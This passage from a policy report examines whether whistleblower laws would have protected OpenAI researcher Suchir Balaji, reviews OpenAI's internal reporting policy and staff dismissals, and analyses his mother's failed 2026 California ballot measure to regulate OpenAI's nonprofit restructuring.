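The petition would put Balaji's name on SB 53, a law that would probably not have protected him. He had helped gather training data, and nothing public suggests that he was responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. The subject of his complaint would also have ruled him out, even if the copied works were worth more than $1 billion, because he objected to copying by the developer and SB 53 deals with harm from what a model does.

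The federal bill comes much closer, since it covers former employees and violations of any federal law connected with AI. OpenAI could argue that Balaji's belief was unreasonable, and two lawyers criticised his legal analysis. But federal judges have since disagreed about whether AI training is fair use, which makes it easier to defend his belief as reasonable, even if OpenAI wins.

Balaji would not have met the condition on who receives the report, because he spoke to a newspaper. *An Overview of Whistleblower Protections* (Dinoso and Jencka, 2026) defines a whistleblower as someone who reports suspected wrongdoing to an authorised person or body able to act on it. A newspaper can publicise a complaint but cannot order a company to stop. If Balaji had sent the same essay to a member of Congress, he would have met this condition of the federal bill, but the bill would still not have protected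 the interview. He also disclosed nothing secret, so he had less need than many insiders for a law that overrides confidentiality agreements.

A claim would also require retaliation. Mary Inman, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers against Meta and Theranos, told Frost in *Exclusive Interview on the OpenAI Whistleblower* that Balaji's case was not typical because "he did seem to resign". She usually sees a worker report wrongdoing to a superior and then be excluded and discredited by the company. Some of her clients could not find another job in their field. The federal bill would prohibit blacklisting former employees, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI blacklisted Balaji.

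Ramarao has given conflicting accounts of her son's last months at OpenAI. Her September 2025 account suggests that he told a manager the company was breaking copyright law and that it sidelined him for saying so. If that is right, California's general law might already have given him a claim. But in January 2025 she said he was too afraid to raise the subject, in which case he had made no report for the company to punish.

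To cover what Balaji did, a law would need to keep the federal bill's broad coverage and add protection for speaking to the press. Lawmakers could limit that protection to people who reveal no trade secrets, or to cases where the authorities have failed to act. They have reason to prefer official channels, because an agency can investigate without publishing dangerous technical details. SB 53, for example, exempts employees' reports from California's public records law.

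Ramarao's 2026 request seeks protection for court witnesses that neither SB 53 nor the federal bill provides. The federal bill protects help with government cases, but the Times lawsuit is private, so covering its witnesses would require a further addition.

None of this would address the killing she alleges. Murder is already a crime, and these laws mainly offer remedies such as reinstatement and compensation.

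### OpenAI's policy and how freely its staff can speak

In March 2024, while Balaji worked there, OpenAI opened an anonymous internal "Integrity Line". The company told senators that the line accepted concerns about AI safety and violations of law or company policy. A copyright complaint would have fit that description. OpenAI says it first learned of Balaji's concerns from the Times, but he could have reported them anonymously without the company knowing they were his.

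In October 2024, the month of his interview, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The three-page document covered contractors and referred staff to federal authorities, and in it OpenAI promised not to retaliate. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative reviewed the policy and objected that OpenAI's legal department had too much control. Company lawyers have a duty to protect the company, even when a report accuses it of wrongdoing. The initiative's co-leader, Karl Koch, also co-wrote the article on the federal bill.

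OpenAI later expanded the policy to 13 pages. AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), called it the most comprehensive among leading AI companies. AIWI judged that the revision significantly or partially addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said the work was under way before it received them. The new version makes AI safety a separate category of concern and commits OpenAI to acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30 days.

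AIWI still found no appeals process and no clear sign that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. The policy also lacked an explicit commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may provide them in practice.

A written policy cannot show how managers treat people who object. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently opposed a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissal was retaliation.

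OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 on confidentiality grounds. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three deny leaking information to a news outlet about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni say that their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs and that they tried to follow company rules, which were still changing. Wang says she had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

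The researchers complain that OpenAI punished conduct it had previously treated as normal, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They do not claim to be whistleblowers or accuse the company of illegal retaliation. They have an obvious interest in this account, but they also say staff could once disagree openly and consult outside experts.

They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. But in November, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR and three other outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Korbak and colleagues had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups, but SB 53 does not provide those rules. Safety researchers are the employees most likely to qualify for the law's protection, though it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients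 of protected disclosures.

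## The California ballot measure on OpenAI's restructuring

In March 2025, Ramarao criticised OpenAI's shift towards a for-profit structure in a statement on X, calling it a threat to humanity's future and a betrayal of the company's nonprofit mission, The Express Tribune reported. She also said the shift went against her son's values. His friends recalled that he disliked the company's commercial turn, which gives her claim some support, but his essay did not discuss OpenAI's structure.

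OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Because developing AI was expensive, in 2019 it adopted a structure that paid investors a limited profit while the nonprofit stayed in control. Ramarao's criticism closely resembles the argument in Musk's 2024 lawsuit.

### The restructuring and the attorney general's terms

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that weighs a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns about 26% of it, a stake CalMatters valued at $130 billion.

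Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, made the company's case in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), published that September. He stressed that the nonprofit would both control the company and share in its success. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), he added that the new structure is simpler and gives the nonprofit a direct route to major resources. The foundation will also receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. On this view, commercial growth pays for charitable work. But the arrangement also gives the foundation a financial reason to favour growth over its mission when the two conflict.

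Bonta could review the plan because California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan too. According to Delaware News (2025), her office hired its own financial adviser and coordinated with Bonta's. Fortune (2025) reported that she issued a "statement of no objection".

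Bonta also agreed not to object, on terms recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. When deciding safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain major changes, such as a sale of control or a move out of California.

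The terms allow the two boards to overlap heavily. Only the safety committee's chair and, within a year, one other director must serve on the foundation's board but not the other. The foundation may also give up its controlling shares. The memorandum gives the attorney general time to review such a change but no express veto.

Critics disagreed about how much Bonta had won. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that there were still numerous ways the for-profit company could end up in charge. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original plan, still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But it counted 20 concessions to the two attorneys general and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

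### From undoing the restructuring to policing it

Ramarao filed the ballot measure on 1 December 2025, five weeks after Bonta signed off on the restructuring. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) sponsored it. The first version covered research charities with more than $1 billion in assets, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. It would have let a new state board reverse any conversion to for-profit status since 1 January 2024, including OpenAI's.

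On 5 January 2026, Ramarao submitted a 52-page replacement, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026), which dropped the $1 billion threshold and no longer included an express power to reverse past conversions. A court could have cancelled transactions that violated the act, but OpenAI had restructured before the act existed. The new rules would still have applied to organisations that had already converted, so the measure would have regulated OpenAI's structure without undoing it.

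The text never names OpenAI, but its definitions fit the company closely:

| Term in the measure | Meaning | OpenAI's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable research organization | A tax-exempt nonprofit that does research or creates technology, and has registered or held assets in California | The original nonprofit |
| Conversion | Includes setting up a structure in which a nonprofit keeps control rights over a for-profit company | The October 2025 restructuring |
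| Nonprofit control entity | The nonprofit that holds those rights afterwards | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Conversion agreement | Any commitment to the attorney general in connection with the conversion | Bonta's memorandum |
| Public benefit commitments | Written public promises and mission statements | The mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

The measure would have covered not only OpenAI but any organisation that had received more than $100 million in charitable assets from a research charity. This might have included Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's research. The measure might also have covered a private university that moved valuable patents into a start-up, because transferring "substantial assets" to a for-profit company is a conversion and the text does not define "substantial".

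### The board and the independence rules

A seven-member California Charitable Trust Oversight Board would have enforced the rules. The governor and the attorney general would each have appointed two members, and the secretary of state, controller and treasurer one each. These officials would have chosen mainly from a public list of at least 30 people, drawn up by a committee of academics, technology safety specialists and experts in nonprofit law. They could have picked someone not on the list who met the same criteria, but only with a written explanation.

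The December version reserved up to two board seats for former employees of the organisations under supervision. The January version instead barred anyone who had worked for one of those organisations in the previous five years. It also barred people with financial ties to a significant competitor, which would have excluded employees of Musk's AI company, xAI.

The board's main task would have been to decide what a promise such as "benefit humanity" requires in practice. Anyone could have proposed a standard, and the board would have adopted the best one or combined several. The board would have chosen the company's proposal over another that was about equally good. OpenAI could have objected that a standard was not feasible, but lower profits alone would not have been enough. OpenAI would then have needed an annual certificate of compliance.

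The measure's rules for the foundation's directors were much stricter than Bonta's. At least three-quarters would have had to be independent, with no job, directorship or significant financial tie at the company in the previous three years. These independent directors also could not have been chosen on an executive's recommendation. No officer or employee of the company could have served on the foundation's board, which would have excluded Altman.

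Parts of the measure's text are contradictory. It allows one director to sit on both boards if that person is independent, but it defines an independent director as someone who does not sit on the company's board, so nobody could have used the exception. One section also gives nonprofits 18 months to comply, while another gives them 12.

The deadline would have mattered to OpenAI because a director who left the company's board to satisfy the rules would still not have counted as independent for three years. If most of the foundation's directors sat on both boards, the foundation would have had to replace most of them.

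### Approval for more capable AI

The measure's limits on new technology would have affected OpenAI's daily work most. A supervised developer of advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before "materially expanding" its capabilities. This covered training a significantly more capable system, offering new capabilities to the public, or acquiring much more computing power. The board would normally have had 90 days to decide, but could have taken longer if it explained why.

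If OpenAI had wanted to train a model much better at working without supervision, it would have applied to the board before training began. If OpenAI had a valid certificate, the board would have had to approve the plan unless it found an unacceptable risk to "safety and security", inadequate safety measures, or a conflict with the mission or the public interest.

The definition of safety and security is very broad, however, and includes job losses "without adequate mitigation", fair distribution of economic benefits, privacy and environmental sustainability. The board could therefore have rejected even a model that was secure and hard to misuse if it expected the model to put many people out of work. SB 53, by comparison, does not make developers wait for permission.

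Google, Anthropic and xAI would apparently have avoided this review because none of them began as a charity. OpenAI accepted donations and tax exemptions in return for promises to the public, which justifies holding it to those promises. But the danger of a powerful model does not depend on how its developer first incorporated. As a safety law, the measure would have slowed one leading developer and left its competitors free to continue.

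### Penalties, lawsuits and employees who report violations

The largest fixed penalties would have been:

- Up to $1 million a month for breaking the rules on independent directors.
- Up to $5 million for each breach of an agreement with the attorney general.
- Up to $10 million for expanding AI capabilities without approval, plus any commercial gain.
- Up to $10 million for giving up the nonprofit's control without approval.
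- Up to $20 million for evading the act or committing charitable fraud.

Directors could also have been personally liable, and deliberate violations could have brought up to a year in jail. But the most serious threat to OpenAI was a "recapture fee" of at least the market value of all the charitable assets. The foundation's shares alone were worth about $130 billion. The state would have had to spend the fee on the original charity's purposes.

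If the foundation wanted to let investors elect some of the company's directors, Bonta's terms would require 21 days' notice to the attorney general, while the measure would have required 90 days' notice and a court's approval. Without that approval, the change would have been void, and OpenAI could have faced both a $10 million penalty and the recapture fee.

It is less clear whether the fee could have applied to OpenAI. Under the measure's text, an organisation "shall agree" to pay the fee as a condition of having its conversion approved. Bonta had already accepted OpenAI's restructuring without such an agreement, so a court would probably have had to decide whether voters could add that condition afterwards.

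Any California resident could have sued to enforce the act after giving the board and the attorney general 60 days' notice, unless either was already pursuing the same violations. The attorney general could also have blocked a suit that would interfere with an investigation. A successful plaintiff would have received legal fees and 25% to 50% of the money recovered. A losing plaintiff would have paid OpenAI's costs only if the case was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation.

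Ramarao could have sued as a California resident, and Musk as an early donor. The reward would have encouraged people to bring cases that the state lacked the staff or will to pursue. It would also have encouraged weak claims, since a plaintiff could have gained millions and would rarely have had to pay the other side's costs.

Ramarao had spent a year calling for whistleblower protection, but her measure included surprisingly little of it. The board would have run a confidential channel for reports from employees, former employees and contractors, and current and former employees could have sued over violations. No clause in her text prohibits retaliation against them.

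The measure might still have helped employees indirectly. It would have turned OpenAI's commitments to the attorney general into legal duties, so an employee who reported a breach would have had a stronger claim under California's general whistleblower law. This would not have covered Balaji's complaint, because the measure contains no rule against training on copyrighted work.

### The cost and the failed petition

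The Legislative Analyst's Office, California's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, reviewed the amended text in January. Its *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) put the state's costs at millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, possibly reaching the low hundreds of millions. Fees and penalties would generally have covered these costs, although the state might have had to pay up to tens of millions at the start. The range is wide because nobody knew how many organisations the measure would cover or how often people would sue.

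The office also found it "unclear" whether the state and US constitutions would allow every provision, but did not say which ones were doubtful. The drafters evidently expected a challenge to the rules for past conversions, because they wrote the act so that it would still apply to future conversions if a court struck those rules down. OpenAI might also have objected to California setting new duties for the directors of a Delaware nonprofit.

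No court had to consider these questions. Ramarao could start collecting signatures on 4 February 2026 and needed 546,651 from registered voters by 3 August, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). On 14 August the state declared that the petition had failed because it had too few signatures. Hackeling's *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26212* (2026), which announced the failure, does not give the total or explain the shortfall.

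Money was probably a large part of the problem. In 2024 the average California initiative campaign cost nearly $8.5 million, or about $15 for each signature required, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). In an open letter on its website, the campaign asked Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin for financial support. There appears to be no public record that any of them gave.

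The schedule was also difficult. To reach the November 2026 ballot, campaigns that relied on a random check of signatures were advised to submit them by 17 April. That left Ramarao's campaign about ten weeks, and it would have needed some 7,600 valid signatures a day. It also had to compete with other campaigns for signature gatherers. OpenAI had filed its own measure, on chatbots and children, four days after hers.

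Most initiatives fail at this stage. In *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (2025), Klaus, Singer and Baldassare calculate that only 19% of the 2,152 submitted since the process began in 1911 collected enough signatures. This measure's failure is therefore weak evidence of whether Californians supported the idea, since they never voted on it.

### CANI, Musk and OpenAI's response

CANI had opposed the restructuring before it worked with Ramarao. In 2025 it supported a state bill that could have obstructed OpenAI's plans. Techreport describes CANI's founders as nonprofits, researchers and consumer advocates, but OpenAI suspected that Musk was involved. The company's lawyer pointed to similarities between a CANI letter and Musk's arguments in court.

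OpenAI tried to subpoena CANI for information about its funding. In July 2025 it also complained to California's political ethics regulator, accusing the group of breaking lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk. The company's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, alleged "multiple violations" and asked for an immediate investigation, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

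The similar arguments are weak evidence of a connection, because many critics object to the restructuring for the same reasons. The campaign's public appeal to Musk suggests that it did not have his money in December, although he could have supported it earlier. It is unclear who paid for CANI's work, and no published finding appears to confirm OpenAI's accusations.

EyesOnOpenAI, a larger coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, pursued the same issue separately, through the attorney general rather than the ballot. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta that April, accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, the coalition asked Bonta to reconsider his agreement with the company, citing evidence from the trial in *CA Attorney General Must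 Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI (2025) answered the April petition in a letter to Bonta, complaining of "serious misconceptions" and maintaining that the nonprofit controlled the company. OpenAI appears to have made no public statement about Ramarao's measure.
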